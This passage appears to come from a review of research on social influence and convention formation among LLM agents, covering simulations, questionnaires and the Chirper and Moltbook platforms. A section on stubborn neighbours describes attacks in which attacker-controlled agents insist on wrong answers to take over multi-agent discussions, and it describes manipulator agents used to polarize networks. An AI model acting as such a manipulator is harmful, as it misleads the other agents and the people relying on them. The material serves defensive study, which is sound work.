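Researchers can also measure a trait with a personality questionnaire. Psychologists mostly use the Big Five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) has a model playing a character rate 44 statements from 1 to 5, before and after a text description of one of eleven life events, such as marriage or unemployment. It then calculates the change in score on each dimension. No other agents take part. Some computer scientists prefer the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts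 people into sixteen types using four either-or dimensions. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) uses the MBTI because it is easier to evaluate, but notes that personality researchers criticise its reliability and validity.

A memory summary often carries a change in an agent's traits from one conversation to the next. The agent writes this short text after a conversation, and the program adds it to later prompts.

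Some studies don't allow agents' personalities to change. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), each agent's instructions give it a fixed Big Five profile, which affects whether it shares a news story with its neighbours and therefore what spreads.

If an agent answers a questionnaire while a conversation or its summary is still in the prompt, researchers can't tell whether it has taken on a new trait or is only fitting its answers to the conversation. It would be better to test the agent later, after unrelated tasks, with a new partner and without the transcript.

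### Axelrod's grid with language models

Researchers at Renmin University of China have twice run Axelrod's model with LLM agents. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *YuLan-OneSim*, used it to test a general-purpose simulator. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, then built on that simulator to create S-Researcher, which takes a research question, designs and runs an experiment, and writes a report.

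Both simulations had 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, with five features of five possible values each, and ran for 100 rounds. The features in S-Researcher were music, diet, fashion, politics and leisure. These are the main results:

| | YuLan-OneSim | S-Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbours | Average above 0.50 by round 60 | Pairs sharing at least three features rose from 12% to 50% |
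| Diversity left | 35–40 regions | About 65 different cultures |
| Most common value of each feature | Not reported | Rose from 20% of agents to 32–37% |

Both teams conclude that they reproduced Axelrod's theory, because neighbours became more alike while differences survived across the grid. But Axelrod's runs with these settings ended with a single region, so the theory predicts that the differences disappear. If 35 or 65 cultures were a stable outcome, they would be evidence against the theory.

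More likely, the runs were too short. In *Model 10*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Axelrod's program, runs with ten values per feature took about 70,500 steps on average to reach a stable state. If every LLM agent considered one neighbour per round, 100 rounds would amount to only 10,000 steps. In YuLan-OneSim, the similarity between neighbours was still rising slowly after round 60, and the number of regions was still fluctuating. Running Axelrod's original rule for 10,000 steps from the same start would take little compute and would show how many regions are left at that point.

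Some of the theory was already in the set-up of these simulations. In the S-Researcher study, Wang and colleagues assumed in their research question that people interact more with similar neighbours, and their program made such interactions more likely. That is half of Axelrod's rule, although they write that no established theory guided the agents and that the dynamics came from the model's reasoning instead of coded rules. YuLan-OneSim took its whole scenario from Axelrod. The language model mainly decided whether to adopt a neighbour's features, and almost any tendency to copy will make neighbours more alike.

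Neither study reports a control in which agents revise their features without seeing a neighbour, but the similarity between neighbours probably isn't just the result of a leaning built into the model. In S-Researcher, the average similarity between agents rose only from 0.20 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues call this local convergence, but the average must include distant pairs. Half the neighbouring pairs had a similarity of at least 0.6, so the average for neighbours must be at least 0.30. If neighbours were no more alike than any other two agents, only about 9% of neighbouring pairs would reach 0.6, which means sharing three or more features. A built-in leaning could not explain the gap between 9% and 50%, because it would make distant agents alike too.

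The most common values might have become more common even without neighbours, if the model favours some kinds of music or leisure. The rise may also be smaller than it looks. When 100 agents each draw one of five values at random, the most common value starts with about 25% of the agents on average, so 20% is the right starting point only if the program gave each value to exactly twenty agents.

A more demanding test would use predictions that are hard to guess. For example, Axelrod was surprised to find in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997) that the number of stable regions falls once the grid grows beyond a certain size. Wang and colleagues ran YuLan-OneSim with about 100,000 agents, but only for three rounds, to measure its speed. Each round took about 100 minutes, so even 100 rounds would take about a week. A grid a few times larger than the original would be more practical.

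### Friends, coffee and personality tests

In *AFSPP*, He and Zhang (2024) made an early attempt to shape an agent's preferences and personality through its social ties. They put three GPT-4 agents in a simulated café: Anty, a student; Agnes, Anty's girlfriend; and Qunit, a robot that makes coffee. They measured Anty's preference for coffee by how often Anty chose to drink it, and ran each condition ten times.

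Anty chose coffee in 47% of decisions when the friends had no special instructions, 79% when the researchers told the friends to say they loved coffee, and 20% when the instruction was to say they hated it. The program stored a summary of each conversation and retrieved recent memories about coffee when Anty next had to decide. In one run, Anty explained that coffee had become part of a brainstorming tradition with Agnes. The preference therefore outlasted the conversation, though probably only while the program kept retrieving such memories.

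Anty talked to the friends in the baseline too, so what they said about coffee must have mattered. It is less clear whether their being friends mattered. Anty's instructions also included the sensation that coffee leaves a "very bitter and dry mouth", and removing that line raised the share of coffee choices to 87%. That one line from the researchers had at least as large an effect as two enthusiastic friends. Researchers could test whether the friendship contributes to the effect by putting the same opinions in Anty's memory without saying whose they were.

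He and Zhang also conclude that subjective opinions influence an agent more than objective information. Anty chose coffee 71% of the time when the friends reported a new coffee flavour instead of saying they loved coffee, and 27% of the time when they reported polluted water. These figures are only seven or eight percentage points from those for the matching opinions. With 63 to 81 decisions per condition, that is about one standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

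For the personality experiment, Agnes and Anty had a single conversation of two to four rounds. Agnes was quarrelsome, was gentle, broke up with Anty or proposed marriage. Anty then wrote a reflection on the conversation and used it while answering 93 MBTI questions and a test of "dark" traits. These are some of the average scores:

| Agnes's behaviour | Extraversion (out of 21) | Feeling rather than thinking (out of 23) | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
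|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 8.2 | 6.5 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Quarrelsome | 13.7 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 33.2 |
| Gentle | 16.4 | 10.9 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Break-up | 13.4 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 32.5 |
| Proposal | 15.7 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 36.8 |

He and Zhang say that negative information from social ties is an important cause of dark personality. But Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, fell by about the same amount whether Agnes picked a fight or proposed. Extraversion rose in all four conditions. Changes that hardly depend on what Agnes did may come from having any relationship in the prompt. A neutral conversation would have tested this.

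These changes may not require a peer. When He and Zhang gave Anty an occupation instead of a conversation, the average extraversion score ranged from 3.8 for a conventional occupation to 18.9 for a social one, and the Machiavellianism score fell to between 15.8 and 24.5. A short description can therefore change these scores as much as a conversation with Agnes did.

The scores for feeling and narcissism did depend more on Agnes's behaviour, but they may still not reflect a new personality. After the proposal, Anty strongly agreed with the statement "I insist on getting the respect I deserve", explaining that respect is crucial in any relationship, "including ours". The conversation seems to have changed how Anty interpreted the statement, and a person who gave that answer would not necessarily have become more narcissistic.

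In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, solitary writing produced most of the change in questionnaire scores. A personality shift after a conversation is therefore weak evidence of social influence unless the study includes a solitary-writing control.

### Emerging individuality and lost personas

Interaction might also make identical agents more distinct, or weaken the personas researchers assigned to agents. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on both possibilities, including *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* and *LLM Agents in Interaction*, a study of personality consistency in interacting populations.

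Identical agents can develop different personalities even when they write alone, because each agent's memory fills with different text. An assigned persona can also fade simply because the prompt gets longer. To attribute either change to peers, a study therefore needs a comparison with agents that wrote alone for just as long.

### Stories passed from one model to the next

Some researchers track the text that agents pass on instead of the agents themselves. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had a chain of fifty agents retell a story, each working from the previous agent's version. The agents copied the story exactly in some phases and changed it in others. Some words, such as "magic", lasted through almost the whole chain, while others, such as "learn", soon disappeared. The stories stayed similar in content from about the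 14th version to the 41st.

Perez and colleagues suggest that the chain may have reached an attractor, a form that a story tends towards when it is retold repeatedly. This would be like a built-in leaning, but for stories. However, the agents had no personas, so a chain of fifty is the same as one model rewriting its own output fifty times with no memory of earlier versions. The result therefore reflects how the model changes a text. A control without peers would give the same result, because the chain had no distinct peers to remove.

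The researchers also ran groups of ten agents for ten generations. In each generation, every agent read its neighbours' latest stories and wrote a new one. The stories grew more alike in all three networks. They converged fastest when every agent saw all the others, more slowly when the agents formed two tightly knit groups, and most slowly when they were arranged in a circle.

The difference in convergence speed between the three networks is better evidence than convergence itself that stories spread along the links. Ten agents that each rewrote only their own story might also converge if the model tends to write one kind of story, but that tendency should be equally strong in all three networks. Agents in the fully connected network also read more stories at a time, so a follow-up should hold that number constant. Perez and colleagues ran each network only five times and call their results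 preliminary.

Stories became very similar when agents were told to repeat what they read, and stayed different when agents were told to make theirs as different as possible. Agents described as creative produced more varied stories than agents described as uncreative. Groups with half of each kind behaved more like the all-creative groups, perhaps because one agent's inventions also reach its neighbours' stories. A persona can therefore influence a whole group's writing without spreading to other agents.

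### Whether an evaluator's preferences spread

Agents often judge one another's work, and a judge that prefers one style of answer might teach that style to others. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tested this with three agents running on DeepSeek. Each agent had five strategies for answering, such as going step by step or citing evidence, and the program stored a weight for each. In every round, an agent wrote two answers to a task and an evaluator picked the better one. The program raised the weight of the winning strategy by 8%, lowered that of the losing one by 4% and rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

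One evaluator's instructions favoured structured answers, another's favoured evidence, and the third's were neutral. Liu measured an evaluator's influence over twenty rounds by how far the agent's weights moved:

γ = ‖w_after − w_before‖ / ‖w_before‖

Here w is the list of five weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. If all five weights start at 0.20 and one rises to 0.28 while the others fall to 0.18, γ is 0.2 whether the evaluator liked or disliked the strategy that gained weight. So γ measures how much an agent changed, but not whether it took on the evaluator's preference.

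The average γ for each link between two agents ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. To see how much of this was chance, Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips. In one comparison, real evaluators produced an average γ of 0.202 and coin flips 0.134 (p = 0.18). In another, coin flips produced slightly more change, 0.169 against 0.149 (p = 0.589). This control gives no reliable evidence that preferences spread across even one link.

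To study longer chains, Liu had the first agent evaluate the second, the second evaluate the third, and the third evaluate the first. The product of the three values of γ averaged 0.0126, which Liu interprets to mean that less than 2% of the original preference survived. But the product of three numbers well below 1 is always very small. Coin flips with a γ of 0.169 would give about 0.005, close to the 0.0055 in the run Liu reports in detail. A direct test would be to give the first evaluator opposite preferences in different runs and check whether the last agent's strategies differ accordingly.

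Liu also concludes that preferences die out in a chain but cascade when all agents evaluate one another. Liu counts it as a cascade when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of influences exceeds 1. But Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so three agents with equal influence γ on one another have a largest eigenvalue of 1 + 2γ, and any positive influence meets the criterion. Liu acknowledges this and treats the amount above 1 as the meaningful quantity. The largest eigenvalue was 1.39 for the real evaluators and about 1.19 for the coin flips.

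In the fully connected experiment, the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly an agent uses its strategies, fell by 0.9–1.6%. The entropy started at its maximum, so random changes would also have lowered it.

As a remedy, Liu proposes having several evaluators vote. Three evaluators reduced γ by an average of 69% compared with one. In the run reported in detail, γ fell from 0.264 to 0.073, well below the average for coin flips. This is puzzling because a winning strategy gains 8% whether one evaluator or three chose it. With only four runs, some of the reduction may be due to chance. Replacing all three voters with coin flips would show how low γ can fall when there is no preference to spread.

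## The influence of stubborn, expert and committed agents

The evaluators in Liu's experiment followed the same instructions throughout, so other agents could not change their preferences. In theory, an agent that influences others without being influenced by them has a large advantage, and several groups have tested how large it is in practice.

### One agent that never updates

In the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a fixed agent has a stubbornness of 1. Agents with a stubbornness of 0 are pure averagers. If all the other agents are pure averagers and the fixed agent reaches each of them directly or through a chain of links, they will all end at the fixed agent's opinion, wherever they started.

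To see why, suppose the agents settled anywhere other than the fixed agent's opinion, and consider the agent furthest from it. That agent's opinion is an average of those it sees, so it can stay that far away only if every agent it listens to is equally far away. The same is true of every agent they listen to, and so on along the chain. But the chain eventually reaches the fixed agent, whose distance is zero, so the agents cannot settle anywhere else.

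In the line of three agents from the first section, A started at 1, B and C started at 0, and all three settled on 0.25. If A never moves, B is at 0.25 and C at 0 after one round, B is at 0.375 and C at 0.125 after two, and both keep rising toward 1.

In a large group, averagers can take a long time to reach a fixed agent's opinion. If 99 averagers and one fixed agent all see one another and the averagers weight everyone equally, the gap between the averagers' mean opinion and the fixed agent's shrinks by 1% a round. After ten rounds, about 10% of the gap has closed. With ten fixed agents among the hundred, 65% has closed. Adding fixed agents with the same opinion speeds up convergence but doesn't change the opinion the group converges on.

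A little stubbornness in the others does change it. Let the fixed agent be at 1 and all the others start at 0 with stubbornness s, and let w be the share of their social attention that they give to the fixed agent. They settle at

x = (1 − s)w / (s + w − sw)

When w is 0.01, the other agents' opinions end at 1 if s is 0, about 0.50 if s is 0.01 and 0.08 if s is 0.1. A built-in leaning limits the fixed agent's influence in the same way, because it acts like a second fixed agent. If the leaning has a weight of 0.2 and w is 0.1, the final opinion is a mix of 29% the fixed agent's opinion and 71% the model's own leaning.

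### Stubborn neighbours and trust

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to study attacks on groups of LLM agents that work on a task together. The attacker controls one or more agents and instructs them to insist on a wrong answer. The groups were either fully connected or arranged as a star, in which one central agent talks to all the others. The rule described the discussions well across several models and tasks. A single agent could take over the group if it was stubborn and persuasive enough.

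This good fit doesn't contradict the evidence for a built-in leaning, because Abedini and colleagues' version of the rule pulls an agent back to a belief that can come from the model's training as well as its prompt.

Abedini and colleagues identify three protections: adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, and lowering their trust in possible attackers. Adding agents takes more computing, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree. They therefore propose adjusting trust during the discussion, so that agents give less weight to a neighbour that appears to be manipulating them. In their experiments, this made attacks less successful while the agents still cooperated well.

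The formula above suggests that lowering trust works best when agents are also somewhat stubborn. If s is 0.1, cutting the attention an attacker receives from 10% to 1% reduces its share of the final opinion from 47% to 8%. If s is 0, the same cut only delays the takeover. The defence also has to distinguish an attacker from an honest agent that won't change its opinion because it is right.

### Biased minorities

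*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, by Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), is a direct test of fixed agents in a larger group. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents, who could all see one another, discussed four topics for ten rounds. Up to ten of them always strongly agreed with a policy, which is 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The rest started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one point per round. The table shows how far these other agents moved on average, with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule for comparison:

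| Biased agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action | Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

With no biased agents present (first row), the agents still moved about two thirds of a point or more towards agreement on three of the four topics. This drift is the baseline for the other rows. On climate, the group moved further without biased agents than with two of them, so the 0.61 shift with two isn't clear evidence of their influence. The clearest evidence comes from AI safety regulation, where there was almost no drift and ten biased agents moved the rest by about a point and a half.

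Berjawi and colleagues conclude that LLM agents yield faster than the classical model predicts. This conclusion depends on their setting the classical agents' stubbornness to 0.5. Pure averagers, which have no stubbornness, would have moved by about 1.8 in ten rounds when facing ten fixed agents, further than the Llama agents moved on AI safety regulation. So the comparison mainly shows that Llama agents are less stubborn than 0.5, which agrees with the low estimates from other studies.

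The biased agents also agreed with the proposal on every topic, so a general tendency to agree would have helped them shift the others' opinions. Repeating the experiment with biased agents at −2 would show how much of the shift depends on the direction of the bias.

The other agents' written reasons also came to resemble those of the biased agents, even where their scores moved only moderately. Berjawi and colleagues interpret this as a second kind of influence. But they measured the resemblance with ordinary text embeddings, so agents that had only converged on the same topics could produce a similar result.

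Fixed agents can also polarize a group if they hold opposite opinions. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) turned a few agents into manipulators by moving them to whichever extreme they already favoured and making them post more often and resist persuasion. They picked these agents at random, by their position in the network, or by spreading them over its communities. A small number of well-placed manipulators noticeably increased polarization. Simple averaging of opinions could explain much of this, since each community would drift towards the manipulators on its side. A small part of the increase is automatic, because the measure of polarization includes the manipulators' extreme opinions.

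Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried to reverse the manipulators' effect by assigning some users to argue against them, and by changing what users saw, whom they were connected to or how active they were. Both approaches reduced polarization, but it generally stayed higher than it was without manipulators. Assigning users to argue back also required stronger measures than a real platform could probably take.

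### Whether a campaign worked

The drift in the first row of the table makes it hard to tell whether a campaign changed opinions. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) accounts for this by matching every run with a campaign to a run without one that had the same network, personas and starting opinions. In each run, thirty agents with personas discussed one of eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. In the campaign runs, one campaign agent had instructions to argue for the claim and another to argue against it. Both could send the same number of messages over 25 rounds, and eight rounds without campaign messages followed. A separate model scored opinions from −1 to 1 afterwards.

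Without any campaign, the average opinion changed by −0.15 to 0.15, depending on the claim. It fell most for the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and rose most for the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths.

On the MMR claim, this drift made up about two fifths of the change observed when both campaigns ran. Someone without the matching runs would therefore have overestimated the campaigns' effect by about two thirds. Drift can also make a successful campaign look like a failure. For example, if a campaign raises average opinion by 0.10 while drift lowers it by 0.15, the average falls by 0.05.

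The same caution applies to claims that a campaign united a population, because the variance of opinions fell by 29–45% on every topic even without a campaign.

Even after subtracting the drift, the campaign against the claim about vaccines and child deaths raised support for it by 0.21. Nasim and Fay found out why by checking the campaign agents' messages. The agent assigned to dispute the claim argued for it in 58% of its messages. On MMR, the agent assigned to say that the vaccine causes autism argued that it does not in 97% of its messages. The two campaigns moved opinion in opposite directions only on the three contested claims, where the agents mostly argued their assigned side. When a campaign appears to fail, it may be because its agents did not argue the side they were given.

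Subtracting the drift in a matching run without the biased minority can understate the minority's influence. If a group already drifts close to the end of the scale on its own, as may have happened in some of Berjawi and colleagues' discussions, the minority can move it only slightly further. Agents in a run with a campaign also read more than agents in the matching run. Sending the latter the same number of messages on an unrelated subject would separate the effect of the arguments from that of extra reading.

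The effect of a campaign's timing was less clear. On the question of whether economies can grow without carbon emissions, the campaign in favour gained 0.15 when it sent its messages early and its opponent sent them late, but only 0.06 when both sent them early. Averaged over all schedules, the campaign in favour did slightly better when the two sides campaigned at different times, though the difference could just about be due to chance. The pattern was clearer on vaccines and child deaths. When Nasim and Fay replayed the same schedules with numerical agents that followed a bounded-confidence rule, each side did best by campaigning late.

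### Specialists and experts

An agent might also lead others because it knows more. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies et al., 2026) introduced CoevolveSim, a simulation that separates what a model has learned from what other agents are told about it. In each population, 48 agents judged whether a medical statement was correct, incorrect or neither. One statement was that the drug terbutaline is indicated for asthma. Over ten rounds, agents saw how many of their neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and the neighbours' role labels, such as "mathematician" or "clinical physician".

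In the July 2026 version of their paper, Savcisens and colleagues ran 1,280 simulations with 20 statements and two kinds of network. One kind linked agents at random, and the other was a ring that linked each agent to its nearest neighbours, with a few links moved elsewhere. Some populations used only one general-purpose Llama model, while others mixed it with 14 versions further trained in fields such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity.

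Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement by the share of pairs of agents with the same belief. When agents with the same model received random role labels, this share rose by only 0.04 or 0.05, depending on the network. The labels made individual agents change their beliefs more, but mostly back and forth. With specialists in the population, the share rose by 0.19 in the random network and 0.18 in the ring. The researchers say that specialists more than doubled the shift, but by these figures it was about four times as large.

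Much of this difference could come from how much the groups disagreed at the start. Copies of one model with the same prompt give the same probabilities for each answer, so the agents without distinct roles all began with the same belief and could not move any closer together. Different labels probably created only a little disagreement, while different models created more. A fairer test would compare the share of its initial disagreement that each group removed.

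The mixed groups nevertheless show signs of social influence. A rule that predicted each agent's next belief only from its current belief had an average error of about 0.27 for the final level of agreement in these groups. Adding the distribution of beliefs across the population cut the error to below 0.08. In groups where every agent ran on the general-purpose model and none had a distinct role, the simple rule's error was only about 0.09, and adding the distribution of beliefs did not reduce it.

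There is less evidence that experts lead. Savcisens and colleagues counted an agent as influential if its neighbours tended to change their beliefs a lot right after it changed its own. An agent's identity explained about 5% of the variation in this measure when specialists had random labels, and practically none when all agents ran on the general-purpose model. When the labels matched the agents' real specialities, identity explained only 2.7%, and agreement also rose less. If agents had deferred to labelled experts, accurate labels should have increased both. Most of the specialists had no training in medicine, so the experiment is more about mixing different models than about medical expertise.

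The shape of the network affected how individual agents changed their beliefs, but it made no detectable difference to the rise in agreement. Both networks were quite well connected, with about 14 neighbours per agent in one and 8 in the other. A sparser network might have made more of a difference.

### How conventions arise from pairs

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies LLM agents playing the naming game, which has no right answer and only requires agents to choose the same name. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name, here a single letter, from a list. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same name and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last few games, usually five, but don't know that they belong to a larger group.

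Groups of 24 agents with ten possible names settled on one. With three of the four models, they did so within 15 rounds, and an agent played about two games per round. The agents mostly kept a name after a match and switched after a failure. When Llama 3.1 agents had two names to choose from, they kept their name 99.4% of the time after matching their first partner and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match. When one name happens to become more common, it produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

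When agents first chose between the names Q and M, they showed no significant preference with any of the four models. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents settled on M. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias without an individual one. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, since its groups split 26 to 14, which could be due to chance.

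The bias appears in how agents respond to their past games. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By their third game, agents picked M about 56% of the time overall, and their tendency to keep a winning name then widened M's lead. A test of a single agent can therefore detect the bias, but only if it gives the agent a history.

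Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models had learned about the naming game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising the game isn't enough, because agents still have to adapt to the names they meet. Ashery and colleagues also found a collective bias when they used random strings as names and when they reworded the prompts, and a model is unlikely to have memorised either. The objection matters most to those who treat the agents as evidence about how human conventions begin, since a group of deployed agents would settle on a convention whether or not the models had learned about the game in training.

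### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement and added committed agents, who always used the other name. These are the smallest numbers that overturned the convention:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
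| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents. Claude groups, which had shown little collective bias, were equally hard to move in either direction. Ashery and colleagues cite comparable experiments with people in which the threshold was 25%. The models' figures are rough because each condition had ten runs or fewer and, for most models, the change had to happen within 30 rounds.

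Agents that only average their peers' opinions would eventually adopt the opinion of a single agent that never changes its own, but agents in the naming game can resist a small minority indefinitely. One dissenter often has no effect, as with the conformity thresholds of single agents. Suppose an agent switches names only if at least two of its last five partners used the other name. If 5% of partners are committed agents using the other name, this condition is met about 2% of the time. If 25% are, it is met 37% of the time, and every agent that switches adds to the pressure on the rest.

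The threshold also depends on which two conventions are competing, so a convention that resists one alternative may still be vulnerable to another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of words for which committed agents making up 3% of a DeepSeek population could switch it from one word to the other, while the opposite switch took more than 63%. The threshold can also vary with population size before levelling off in large populations. Moving the group to a third convention first sometimes reduced the total number of committed agents needed, but fewer than 10% of such detours had this effect.

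In these experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put 10,000 agents in networks instead. To make this feasible, they used tables of how four models respond to every possible memory. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had far more links than the rest, the median threshold was 3% when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

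These three figures correspond to similar shares of the network's links. The best-connected 2.5% of agents averaged about 55 links, compared with 8.6 for the whole network, so they had about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents would have about the same share, as would the least connected 35%, with four or five links each. The match is only approximate because the medians pool different models and word pairs, but it suggests that a committed minority needs a certain share of the interactions, regardless of how many agents it has.

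Conventions were usually easier to overturn in networks than when everyone could meet, even when committed agents were placed at random. For Phi-4, overturning the favoured convention took a median of 29% committed agents when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had only four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the threshold rose from 24% to 31%. Passaro and colleagues warn that tests in which everyone can meet may overstate how robust a population would be in a real network. For Llama's favoured conventions, such tests would understate it.

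## What happens on social platforms populated by agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided which agents could meet and what they would discuss. On Chirper.ai and Moltbook, two social platforms for LLM agents, agents with personas written by thousands of people have spent months choosing whom to follow and what to write about. The platforms can therefore show whether agents influence one another without being prompted to update their opinions. But nobody assigned the agents to their neighbours at random, so it is hard to tell what caused any change.

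### How Chirper and Moltbook work

Chirper opened in April 2023 and resembles X. A person writes a short description of an agent's identity, interests and personality, and can then only watch. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, explain that the platform repeatedly offers each agent a few possible actions, such as following an account or liking a recent post, and the agent picks among them. The platform keeps a brief summary of the agent's past encounters rather than full conversations. The summary includes whether the agent's dealings with another agent were broadly positive or negative.

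Chirper switched its agents from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, and later moved towards Google's Gemini. Fadaei and colleagues name Claude 3.7 as the main model for the year to April 2024, but Anthropic did not release that model until 2025, so it is unclear which models wrote most of the posts.

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts. They run on open-source software called OpenClaw, and their owners configure them through text files (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*). One file, SOUL.md, shapes the agent's character, and an optional one, MEMORY.md, carries information between sessions. Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Because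 owners keep the files, they can steer a Moltbook agent much more than anyone can steer a Chirper agent.

A security failure also let humans post as any agent, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

Moltbook had about 2.6 million registered agents by February 2026, but most seem to do little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Meta bought the platform in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). A public archive shows agents still posting in May.

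### Did similar agents connect, or did connected agents become similar?

Suppose the posts of agents who follow each other have an average similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for random pairs. A single snapshot can't show whether the agents were already that similar when they connected, which is selection, or started at 0.3 and became more alike afterward, which is influence.

Measuring how similar two agents are when they connect and again later helps, but can still mislead. Two agents whose owners made them cryptocurrency enthusiasts may connect and then both write about the same market crash, becoming more alike without either influencing the other. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook, cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational studies generally cannot separate selection from influence. At most, researchers can make one explanation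 more plausible than the other by ruling out particular alternatives.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, looked for both on Chirper, using 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They represented each agent by the average embedding of its posts. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own community in the follow network as to agents outside it, and 1.91 times as similar to the agents they followed as to those they did not.

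Hashemi and Macy treat the second figure as evidence that agents were already similar when they connected. But they define an agent's average over all its posts, including those it wrote after the tie formed, so influence could have produced some of the ratio.

To test for influence, the researchers measured how the similarity between connected agents changed with the length of their connection. It rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so the backstories people wrote cannot explain all of the increase.

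Averaging may still explain part of the rise. A single post is a noisy sample of what an agent writes about, and averaging more posts cancels more of the noise. Suppose two agents have enough in common that their single posts have an average similarity of 0.1. The averages of fifty posts each would then have a similarity of about 0.85, although neither agent had changed. If Hashemi and Macy's averages included more posts in later months, similarity would have risen without any influence between agents. Plotting the same curve for agents who never connected would show how much of the rise needs a social explanation.

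Hashemi and Macy also found that agents' posts moved away from their backstories over time. Influence from other agents could explain this, but so could a change of model or a built-in leaning. They call their study descriptive rather than causal.

Political sorting was weaker among agents than among people by one measure and stronger by another. Assortativity, the tendency to connect with similar accounts, was 0.13 among agents with clear political views, compared with 0.58 in a human network. But the agents scored 0.78 on a measure of how one-sided the accounts they followed were, above the human range of 0.33 to 0.42. Most of that score probably reflects the population's political makeup, because 84% of these agents were liberal and would score about 0.69 even if they followed each other at random.

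### Gendered language on Chirper

Fadaei and colleagues used separate statistical models for selection and influence. They kept 20,080 English-language agents with at least 100 posts each. GPT-4o-mini scored each agent's combined posts for every week from 0 (stereotypically masculine language) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). In a check on 1,000 Twitter users, this scoring method matched the labelled gender 84% of the time.

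The score also reflects what an agent writes about. For example, a week of posts about extreme sports and AI received a 20. Agents who share a hobby will tend to have similar scores, so some of the apparent gender homophily may come from agents connecting over shared interests.

Agents followed others with similar scores. The correlation between followers' scores and those of the accounts they followed was positive in all 52 weeks, but close to zero in randomised networks where each agent kept the same number of ties.

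Fadaei and colleagues tested for selection by modelling how the difference between two agents' scores affected the odds that one would start following the other in the next week, controlling for agents' tendency to follow back. In the first eight weeks, each extra standard deviation of difference lowered those odds by 17.5%. This preference for similar agents disappeared in weeks 9 to 16, gave way to a slight preference for different agents in weeks 17 to 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

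Fadaei and colleagues suggest that similarity mattered less as the network became denser. However, Chirper switched to open-source models in July 2023, during the same weeks (9 to 16) that the preference disappeared, so the new models may have chosen differently.

For influence, they used this regression:

change in an agent's score = φ × its score last week + γ × average score last week of the agents it follows + agent effect + week effect

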